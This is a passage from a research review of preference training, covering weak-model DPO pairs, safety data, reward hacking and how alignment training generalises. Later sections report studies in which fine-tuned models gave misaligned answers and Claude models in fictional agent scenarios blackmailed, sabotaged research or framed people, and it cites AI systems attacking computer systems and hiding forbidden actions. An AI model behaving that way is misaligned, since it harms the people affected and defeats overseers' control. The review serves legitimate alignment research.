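| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference had almost no effect, so the gain came from the direction of the difference and not from DPO itself. This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis. It also shows a risk of this method. The model with 81 headings was turning nearly every word into a heading, and nothing in the pairs showed when more headings stopped being an improvement.

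In the third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The order of these results fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is too small to be strong evidence on its own.

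### Model size in place of a judge

The main test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning Llama 3 models into assistants. Its developers collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000 for the scoring. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed the strong models and the judge. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote every chosen response and the 1.5-billion version wrote every rejected one. They also tried two other pairs of small models. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks:

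| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | | 63.0 |

The best small pair beat the Tülu 3 data by 0.4 points. Almost all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 36.1 against 32.8, and the averages on the other ten benchmarks are practically equal. The researchers also picked the best of five random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers did. The result is better described as a tie, which is still remarkable for data that took about 6% as much computation to generate.

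A teacher that is weaker on average can still be much stronger than the student on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark and the student scored 31.2, so the student may have improved to 42.6 just by learning from a better model. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a fairer test with the Llama pair because the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.7 and the student 76.0. DPO raised the student's score to 81.5.

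Using size as the label worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9. (The weak models here only write the responses. A later section covers weak models that label them.)

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average gap between chosen and rejected responses widened, up to about 0.55 points, and then the gains levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they reached the student's own level, but added little beyond it. Pan and colleagues, however, found large gains from better chosen responses. Different outcome measures may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues mainly measured which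 answers GPT-4 preferred, whereas most of Geng and colleagues' eleven benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than before training. Both used chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, with rejected responses from the 32-billion or the 14-billion version. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. The researchers suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because lowering their probability suppresses good behaviour. A useful pair may therefore need a rejected response that is bad compared with the student's own.

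Safety results suggest another way in which a larger model can be the wrong one to prefer. The student's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the best Qwen pair, and to 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is less resistant to jailbreaks than the 1.5-billion version (57.6 against 71.1), so on this measure the pairs favoured the worse model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered the student's score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one.

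### How two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO policy, π(y) ∝ ref(y) × (chosen(y)/rejected(y))^(1/β), implies that pairs from weaker models can improve a stronger one. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and β is 1. The student answers correctly 80% of the time, the model that writes the chosen responses 60%, and the model that writes the rejected responses 40%. The right answer's probability is multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the wrong answer's by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. After rescaling, the student answers correctly 90% of the time.

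That calculation concerns a single question, for which the teachers have sampled many answers. Geng and colleagues prove a result for a student that must generalise to new inputs, using logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of d random numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Its label is 1 on one side of the plane perpendicular to a true direction θ* and 0 on the other. The student and both teachers each have their own direction, and the error rate of each is the angle between its direction and θ*, divided by 180°. A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° from θ*, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

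For each input, the stronger teacher's label is the chosen response and the weaker teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is

−( log p(chosen label) − log p(rejected label) )

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, exactly one is right, more often the stronger one. If their errors point in unrelated directions, the teachers disagree on about 44% of inputs, made up of 27% where the stronger one is right and 17% where the weaker one is.

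Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, with each scaled to length 1. The stronger teacher is closer to θ*, so this difference always points partly towards θ*, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, which can push the student off course. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with θ*. A short enough step improves the student if

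(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the errors in θ_c − θ_r line up with errors the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers would improve the student.

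But the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are perpendicular, the best stopping point takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Moving a little more than twice as far cancels the gain, and training without limit brings the student down to 57%, which is worse than either teacher. The theorem explains why the direction can be right and why early stopping matters, but it does not predict a gain anywhere near the six points that Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained.

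It also assumes normally distributed inputs, a linear rule that classifies them perfectly, and a loss without DPO's reference model. The most doubtful assumption for language models is that the teachers' errors have no particular relation to the student's. Models train on overlapping text and share many tendencies, and two models from one family may differ as consistently in style as in quality.

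### A shortcut to the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine what happens when the same two models write every pair. Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as whether it uses bullet points. Let p_c be the rate at which the chosen responses show it and p_r the rate for the rejected ones. A very simple classifier looks only at this feature. It guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both or neither have it. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, there are four cases:

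| Chosen has it | Rejected has it | Probability | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Always |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Half the time |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Half the time |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Never |

Its accuracy is 0.72 + (0.18 + 0.08)/2 = 0.85. In general it is

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[ p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r) ] = ½ + (p_c − p_r)/2

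If the rejected responses show the feature more often, the classifier can reverse its guess, so the accuracy becomes ½ + |p_c − p_r|/2. The proof assumes that the two models write their responses independently, but the result doesn't require this. Without the reversal, the accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the probability that only the chosen response shows the feature and the probability that only the rejected one does. That difference equals p_c − p_r even if the responses are correlated.

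Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves this accuracy unchanged. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose one model puts its final answer in a box 90% of the time in mathematics and 20% in coding, while the other does so 20% of the time in mathematics and 90% in coding. In a dataset split equally between the two subjects, both use boxes 55% of the time, so the feature appears useless for predicting the label. Within each subject, however, it predicts the label with 85% accuracy, and the student can identify the subject from the prompt.

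DPO could amplify such a habit strongly, as the two-answer calculation above shows. With β = 1, teachers who were right 60% and 40% of the time multiplied the student's odds of a right answer by 2.25. Teachers who used bullet points in 90% and 20% of their answers would multiply the student's odds of using them by 36, which would take a student from 50% to 97%. The loss has no term that separates the useful difference in accuracy from the useless one in formatting.

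The accuracy formula applies equally to features that developers want, such as correctness, so a predictable label does not prove that the student learned the wrong thing. Curci and colleagues therefore looked for signs of shortcuts in the data. The response from Qwen3-4B was longer than the one from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a comparable dataset with many generators and a judge, the chosen response was longer in only 55%. Responses paired from the OLMo 2 family had almost no difference in length, but their formatting still differed. On GSM8K problems, a classifier that saw only eleven formatting features, such as bold text and answer markers, reached an AUROC of 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 models. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing gives 50%.) For a second pair of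 models, picked as an extreme example, it reached 100%. A later section describes a related problem in safety data, where the chosen and rejected responses can be easy to separate.

They also tracked how often the student's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. During training, this figure was about 27 percentage points higher with single-pair data than with the judged data, yet the benchmark scores hardly improved. The researchers call this reward hacking. Their argument assumes that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses was the same in both datasets, which is doubtful because different models wrote them. A wider gap in the single-pair data would also make its pairs easier to order, but it should have raised the benchmark scores too, so their explanation remains plausible.

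### One pair of generators against many

For their main comparison, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset that accompanied OLMo2-1B-SFT, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters. Many models had written its responses and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts and replaced the responses with new ones from a single pair of models, always preferring the larger model's. On four benchmarks, where the starting average was 38.75, the changes were:

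| Preference data | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Original, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 |

The learning rates do not seem to explain the gap, because the researchers added lower rates to the search after noticing that the usual ones often damaged students trained on single pairs. The original dataset also did better than Qwen3 4B over 0.6B for all six other students they tried, which were chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

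This comparison changes two things at once, because the original dataset had both more generators and a judge. To test diversity alone, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. For each prompt they drew two models from different tiers and preferred the response from the higher tier. The figures are changes in the average over seven benchmarks:

| Student | Average single pair | Nine generators, no judge | Original, with judge |
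|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Pooling responses from nine models closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap with the original dataset for the first three students, and none of it for Mistral. For Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral, the best of the five single pairs did better than the nine-model pool. More generators probably help, but most of the original dataset's advantage must come from the judge or from other differences between the responses.

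Using several pairs of generators may help because their stylistic differences can cancel. If one pair differs by +0.7 in its use of bullet points, a second by −0.5 and a third by +0.1, and each supplies a third of the data, the average difference is 0.1. Bullet points then predict the label with an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the first pair alone. The generators have to vary within each subject for this to work, because if one pair supplied all the mathematics data and another all the coding data, style would still predict the label in each subject.

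Pooling responses from more models does not remove all bias. If stronger models generally write longer answers, chosen responses will be longer on average no matter how many models are included. A judge who prefers long answers increases this length bias.

Under the tier system, a student could learn another shortcut, predicting every label by recognising each model's style. Top-tier models always wrote chosen responses, bottom-tier models always wrote rejected ones, and every pair included at least one of the two. Recognising nine models' styles is harder than learning a single formatting habit, but it remains possible. A judge weakens the link between model and label because the same model can win on one prompt and lose on the next, which may be part of why the judged data did better.

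### How far the results conflict

The experiments differ in most parts of their setup, but both groups used a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the response's length.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models |
| Main generators | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
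| Prompts | From the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data | From OLMo2-1B's preference data |
| Benchmarks | 11 | 7, or 4 for OLMo2-1B |

The closest match is between the two OLMo 2 students. Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter one on Qwen 2.5 pairs and, for comparison, on OLMo 2's own judged pairs. Four of their benchmarks cover the same ground as those used for the 1-billion-parameter student: instruction-following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics. On those four, the average gains were:

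| Student | Judged pairs from many models | Single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.8 | −0.1 |

The choice of benchmarks therefore cannot account for the conflict. That leaves the students and the generators, and neither group tested the other's combination.

For the 1-billion-parameter student, the chosen responses came from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so these runs test whether model size can substitute for a judge and provide little evidence about learning from weak data. Some of the rejected responses were probably too good. OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which wrote the rejected side of two pairs, scores 67.5% on GSM8K, while the student started at 51.9%. Training the student away from answers better than its own resembles the cases in which preferring Qwen 72B responses over 32B or 14B ones did harm. The three pairs that lowered the student's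 score all had rejected responses from OLMo2-1B-Instruct or the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, while the two with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B raised it slightly. However, these differences are all small, and another student, Qwen2-1.5B, gained most from an OLMo 2 pair.

How failed responses are handled may also matter. In the Qwen 2.5 data, the rejected responses were longer on average than the chosen ones (777 tokens against 709), which Geng and colleagues attribute to small models repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues removed responses that hit the limit. This is sensible cleaning, but it discards some of the clearest examples of bad writing, as well as long rejected responses that would help offset the preference for long answers.

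### Olmo 3 and the combination of both methods

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes the method in a full training pipeline. The family's Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Few open models of this kind were available to form a varied pool, so the developers used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter development version to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

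The hypothesis's first condition is that the chosen response is no better than the student's and that imitating it fails to help. This case meets only the second part. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, is much stronger than the student and averaged 83.2 on the same tests, yet imitating its responses made the student worse. The developers suspect that the student had already seen better examples during supervised fine-tuning. A failed attempt at imitation may therefore be a poor reason for a developer to discard a dataset.

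For the Instruct models, which answer without the long reasoning, the developers compared several kinds of preference data on a 7-billion-parameter student. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs, with newer generators and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weaker generators added | 56.3 |
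| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Better generators and a better judge brought no improvement at first. The developers think the new responses were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones barely differed. Making the rejected responses worse did raise the score, which supports the idea that contrast matters even with a judge.

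Curci and colleagues also tested the pair Qwen3 32B over 0.6B. It added 5.7 points here and 0.67 points to their 1-billion-parameter student, so the pair can be useful. Student size cannot be the only reason for the difference, because Mistral-7B lost 0.14 points with the same pair.

Combining the two kinds of data gave the best result, but about two thirds of the improvement over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning problems, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Repeated evaluations of a model on that test typically varied by only about 0.4 points, so evaluation noise cannot explain the increase, though a difference between training runs might. Three of the nine scores fell slightly.

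With the Qwen3 data, performance on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset, which fits the early stopping in the logistic-regression proof.

They also found a length bias in both kinds of data. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was longer by more than 500 tokens. For the chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO but produced more concise answers, and the model was stronger after the reinforcement learning that followed. The filter addresses one spurious feature that is easy to measure. It would not remove differences in habits such as bold text and answer markers, which separated the OLMo 2 pairs even without length.

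## Safety training on responses and situations from elsewhere

Geng and colleagues trained a student on preference pairs that other models had written on many subjects. The student improved on general benchmarks but became less resistant to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues tested whether the source of the responses also matters when every prompt comes from a safety dataset. For one of their models, the rate of harmful answers was 3% with responses from one source and 62% with responses from another.

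### Seven ways to build safety pairs

The experiment started from six pre-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then DPO on 10,000 pairs. Every DPO run used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and varied only the responses and how they were labelled.

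In one recipe, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Two other recipes applied the reward model to a pool of responses from several models. One pool came from all six small models, and the other added responses from GPT-4o and four larger open models. Another recipe kept the dataset's original human-labeled pairs.

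The remaining three recipes did not use a judge to compare the two responses. The chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the dataset's human-chosen responses, and the rejected response always came from the model being trained.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

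| Preference pairs | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, reward model | 10 | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |
| Pool of eleven models, reward model | 25 | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs, human labels | 22 | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
| Pool of six models, reward model | 39 | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
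| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |

The models that learned from their own sorted responses were the safest in all six cases. The three recipes without a judge were far worse than the rest. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and reported the same pattern.

When the researchers applied the recipes to UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by no more than two points across recipes. They conclude that the problem is specific to safety, but these tests may detect the effects of preference training poorly. In the experiments described earlier, the source of the responses changed win rates on open-ended questions by much more. Some individual test scores also changed much more than the averages. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen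 ones, Mistral v0.3 scored 10 points lower on the knowledge test MMLU than with the original pairs, and 11 points higher on TruthfulQA.

### The missing judge

Two of the recipes have the same chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones. The average attack success rate was 26% when the rejected response was the one human annotators had turned down, and 57% when it was the model's own response. The chosen responses alone therefore cannot explain the bad results.

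A likely reason is that many of the model's own responses were safe. Some must have been good examples, because training on the best of them produced the safest models. Without a judge, however, all of them count as rejected, including the refusals. A human-chosen response can also be harmful, since the annotators only picked the better of two.

Suppose the rejected responses come from a model that already refuses 80% of harmful requests, while 60% of the chosen responses are refusals. If the two are independent, 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4) have a harmful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. Only 12% (0.2 × 0.6) have the reverse, so the dataset would mostly teach the model to stop refusing.

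Wang and colleagues describe a variant that could test this explanation, in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's response and one from the model being trained, but their full table of safety results has no figures for this variant. The table also omits attack success rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether the recipes without a judge made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

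Mislabelled refusals are a less convincing explanation for the pairs with GPT-4o, which probably refuses harmful requests at least as often as a small model does. Wang and colleagues' explanation may be better for those pairs.

### A loss that falls too quickly

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With the model's own sorted responses, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. Wang and colleagues interpret the sudden drop as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model learns the stylistic differences between the two sources without learning to be safe.

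To look for such differences in the data, they trained a linear classifier, a simple model that adds up weighted features of a response, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the classifier scored nearly all the chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. Data that a linear classifier can separate cleanly are called linearly separable. When both kinds of response came from the model itself, the scores overlapped. This fits the generator-bias formula from the previous section, since anything GPT-4o does more often than the model helps to predict the label.

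An easily learned difference between the two responses in a pair could keep the model from learning a useful one, because DPO's gradient weakens as the loss for the pair falls. At a loss of 0.01, the σ factor in the gradient is about a fiftieth of its original size. If style alone has brought the loss that low, the model can learn very little about safety from the pair.

However, separable data are not necessarily bad. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected response a harmful answer, a linear classifier could separate them easily, and the model would still learn to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across all six models and found the lowest rates at moderate separability. They suggest that pairs very hard to separate carry too weak or inconsistent a signal. But their main example of highly separable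 data, with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, also lacked a judge, so the comparison cannot show which of the two raised the attack success rate.

They also tried to remove three possible shortcuts from the pairs with human-chosen responses, starting from an attack success rate of 51%:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49 |
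| No stray speaker labels, list symbols or other formatting debris | 60 |
| Only pairs whose two responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant | 53 |

None of these changes is clearly larger than the chance variation expected from 100 requests. The researchers suspect subtler features are responsible. But in all three versions, the model's own response was still always the rejected one, so mislabelled refusals could explain the results equally well.

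### Own responses against a pool

Comparing a model's own responses with the two pools is the fairest test of the source, because the reward model labelled the pairs in all three cases. The differences here are much smaller, with average attack success rates of 14% for a model's own responses and 22% and 28% for the pools. With 100 requests, a rate near 30% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so many of the gaps for single models could be due to chance. Qwen2-7B's rate, for example, was 27% with its own responses and 30% with the larger pool. A model's own responses are unlikely to have done better six times by chance, although all six results depend on the same 100 requests.

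They also depend on GPT-4o as the judge. The order reverses under the paper's other measure, which is based on stock refusal phrases and gives an average attack success rate of 54% for models trained on their own responses and 36% for those trained on the larger pool. GPT-4o is probably the better judge, since the phrase count rated 89% of one Mistral model's answers as successful attacks, while GPT-4o judged only 3% to be successful. The larger pool includes several chat models that refuse in standard phrases, and a model trained on it may simply have picked up the wording.

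Wang and colleagues conclude that safety data work best when they resemble what the model already writes. The results from the two pools do not fit that conclusion well. The larger pool adds responses from five stronger models, which should make it less like what the small models write, yet it gave safer results on average than the smaller one.

Relying on a model's own responses also has a risk. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that if a model's better responses also tend to contain some bias, judges who choose for quality will often prefer the biased responses, and training on those preferences will amplify the bias.

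### Ranking the data by probability

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used a response's probability under the model being trained, rather than who wrote it, to measure its distance from that model. They trained with supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs, so their results apply to response shift in general, not to DPO in particular.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. A common remedy is inoculation, which adds an instruction to the training examples that requests the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Because the bad answer then follows the instruction, training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

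Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model may answer ordinary questions well but still misbehave when its prompt contains the training instruction or something like it. They call this conditional misalignment.

To see how it depends on the data, they had five models of different sizes write deliberately wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. They fine-tuned two of the five, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. For each, they ranked the five answers to every question by the probability the model gave them before fine-tuning, and made a separate training set from the answers at each rank. They trained each model on each set, with and without inoculation, then gave it the inoculation instruction and asked general questions, such as how to make money quickly.

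With inoculation, DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2% for the most probable set to 8.7% for the fourth, then fell to 7.4% for the least probable. Qwen's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four sets. Without inoculation, DeepSeek's rate stayed between 17.9% and 24.9% and fell slightly as the sets became less probable. The researchers describe Qwen's rates without inoculation as relatively flat too, although they ranged from 5.8% to 17.3%.

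Distance may matter here partly because it determines how much a model learns. When a model is instructed to give wrong answers, its own wrong answers are close to what it would write anyway, so fine-tuning on them changes little. Another model's answers are less likely under the model being trained, so they cause larger updates. Without the instruction, a wrong answer is unlikely no matter who wrote it, which would explain why the rates were high even for the nearest set. Ranking the answers by distance also partly sorts them by author, since the nearest set is mostly the model's own answers and the furthest set is mostly answers from smaller or less similar models.

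The paper defines the outcome measure for this experiment as the share of "obviously wrong" answers but discusses the results as misalignment, so some of the answers counted may be silly rather than harmful.

Other experiments in the paper compare a model's own responses with those of one other model. These are the percentages of misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated or resembled the inoculation:

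| Model in training | Training data | Own responses | Another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, compared with DeepSeek's | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, compared with GPT-4.1's | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | The same comparison, with a stricter filter | 2.3 | 11.5 |
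| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | 0.0 | 8.0 |

Training a model on its own responses was never worse than training it on another model's. For Qwen, though, it made a difference only with the stricter filter, which rejected most of GPT-4.1's answers, so the ones that remained were unusual. In the coding experiment, the source of the training data mattered without inoculation too. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of ordinary questions after training on insecure code from Claude, and to 28.7% after training on its own insecure code. The finding that distance matters only for inoculated models therefore holds for the trivia data but not in general.

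### Behaviour that stays in one situation

Dubiński and colleagues also found that misbehaviour can remain largely confined to prompts that resemble those on which a model learned it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. A safety test like the one Wang and colleagues used, with 100 requests of one type, could miss this kind of failure completely.

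Good behaviour learned in training can also be limited to situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models acted as agents that could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of test runs.

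The main experiments again used supervised fine-tuning, here on transcripts of good behaviour, with no rejected responses. One kind of data had scenarios much like those in the test. The other consisted of chats in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced. In the test, the model faced the dilemma itself and had to act rather than advise.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned test runs |
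|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, responses written under added ethical instructions | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. More importantly, in separate automated audits for many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

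### Why the advice carried over

The advice data had better responses as well as unfamiliar situations, so the situations may not be the only reason it made better training data. Claude wrote each response with an added instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Another instance of Claude then rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of that document more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misaligned test runs was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they instead left out a step that improved the prompts, the rate rose only to 2%.

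Without the rewriting, the advice data did much worse than test-like scenarios whose responses Claude had written under similar instructions (19% against 3%), though the test-like set was about ten times larger. The researchers do not report the most useful comparison, which would be training on test-like scenarios with rewritten responses. The effects of that training might have carried over to the audits as well.

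The experiment also limits what we can conclude from Wang and colleagues' ranking. The model itself wrote the ordinary good responses to test-like scenarios, and an AI judge removed every transcript in which it misbehaved. This is close to Wang and colleagues' safest recipe, though without rejected responses, but it reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model was a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations.

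The responses written under added instructions contained more explicit reasoning about ethics. Kutasov and colleagues therefore argue that a model generalises better when it learns why an action is right than when it only sees the action. They found more support when they used training data even less like the test. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, all in the style of pre-training text, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail.

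Varying the situations also helped. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but gave the model more varied instructions and a list of tools that it did not need. Its behaviour in the test scenarios improved somewhat faster than with plain chat prompts. The tools made the training look a little more like work as an agent, so the gain may come from a smaller difference between training and test prompts as well as from variety.

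Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later, is less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also cites recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training data can carry over to distant situations. They also warned that their audits could not rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

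Some newer evidence is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced those failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But these results are only for the strongest methods the agents tried, and all ten failures already had public benchmarks the agents could use to measure progress.

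## Selective Preference Optimization: picking key tokens from an older dataset

The methods described so far train on every token of the responses they use. If an old dataset contains poor responses, the model learns from the bad parts as well as the useful ones. Yang and colleagues developed Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), which selects about 30% of the tokens in each response and trains only on those. They posted the paper in August 2024 and presented it at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2025.

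The out-of-distribution test of Selective Preference Optimization (SePO) used LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset from 2022. With this dataset, four other training methods made the model worse, while SePO gave slightly better scores.

The idea of selecting tokens came from a small study in which GPT-4 assigned a reward to every token in 1,000 samples from each of two datasets. In UltraFeedback's chosen responses, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the total reward. In a question-answering dataset, the top half held just over 80%. The rewards were unevenly spread, but by GPT-4's measure, keeping only 30% of the tokens would still discard more than a fifth of the total.

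### How SePO selects tokens

GPT-4 would be an expensive way to score a whole dataset, so SePO gets its scores from a small model trained with DPO. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on example answers. This is the reference model.
2. Train a copy of it with DPO on preference pairs. The result is the oracle model.
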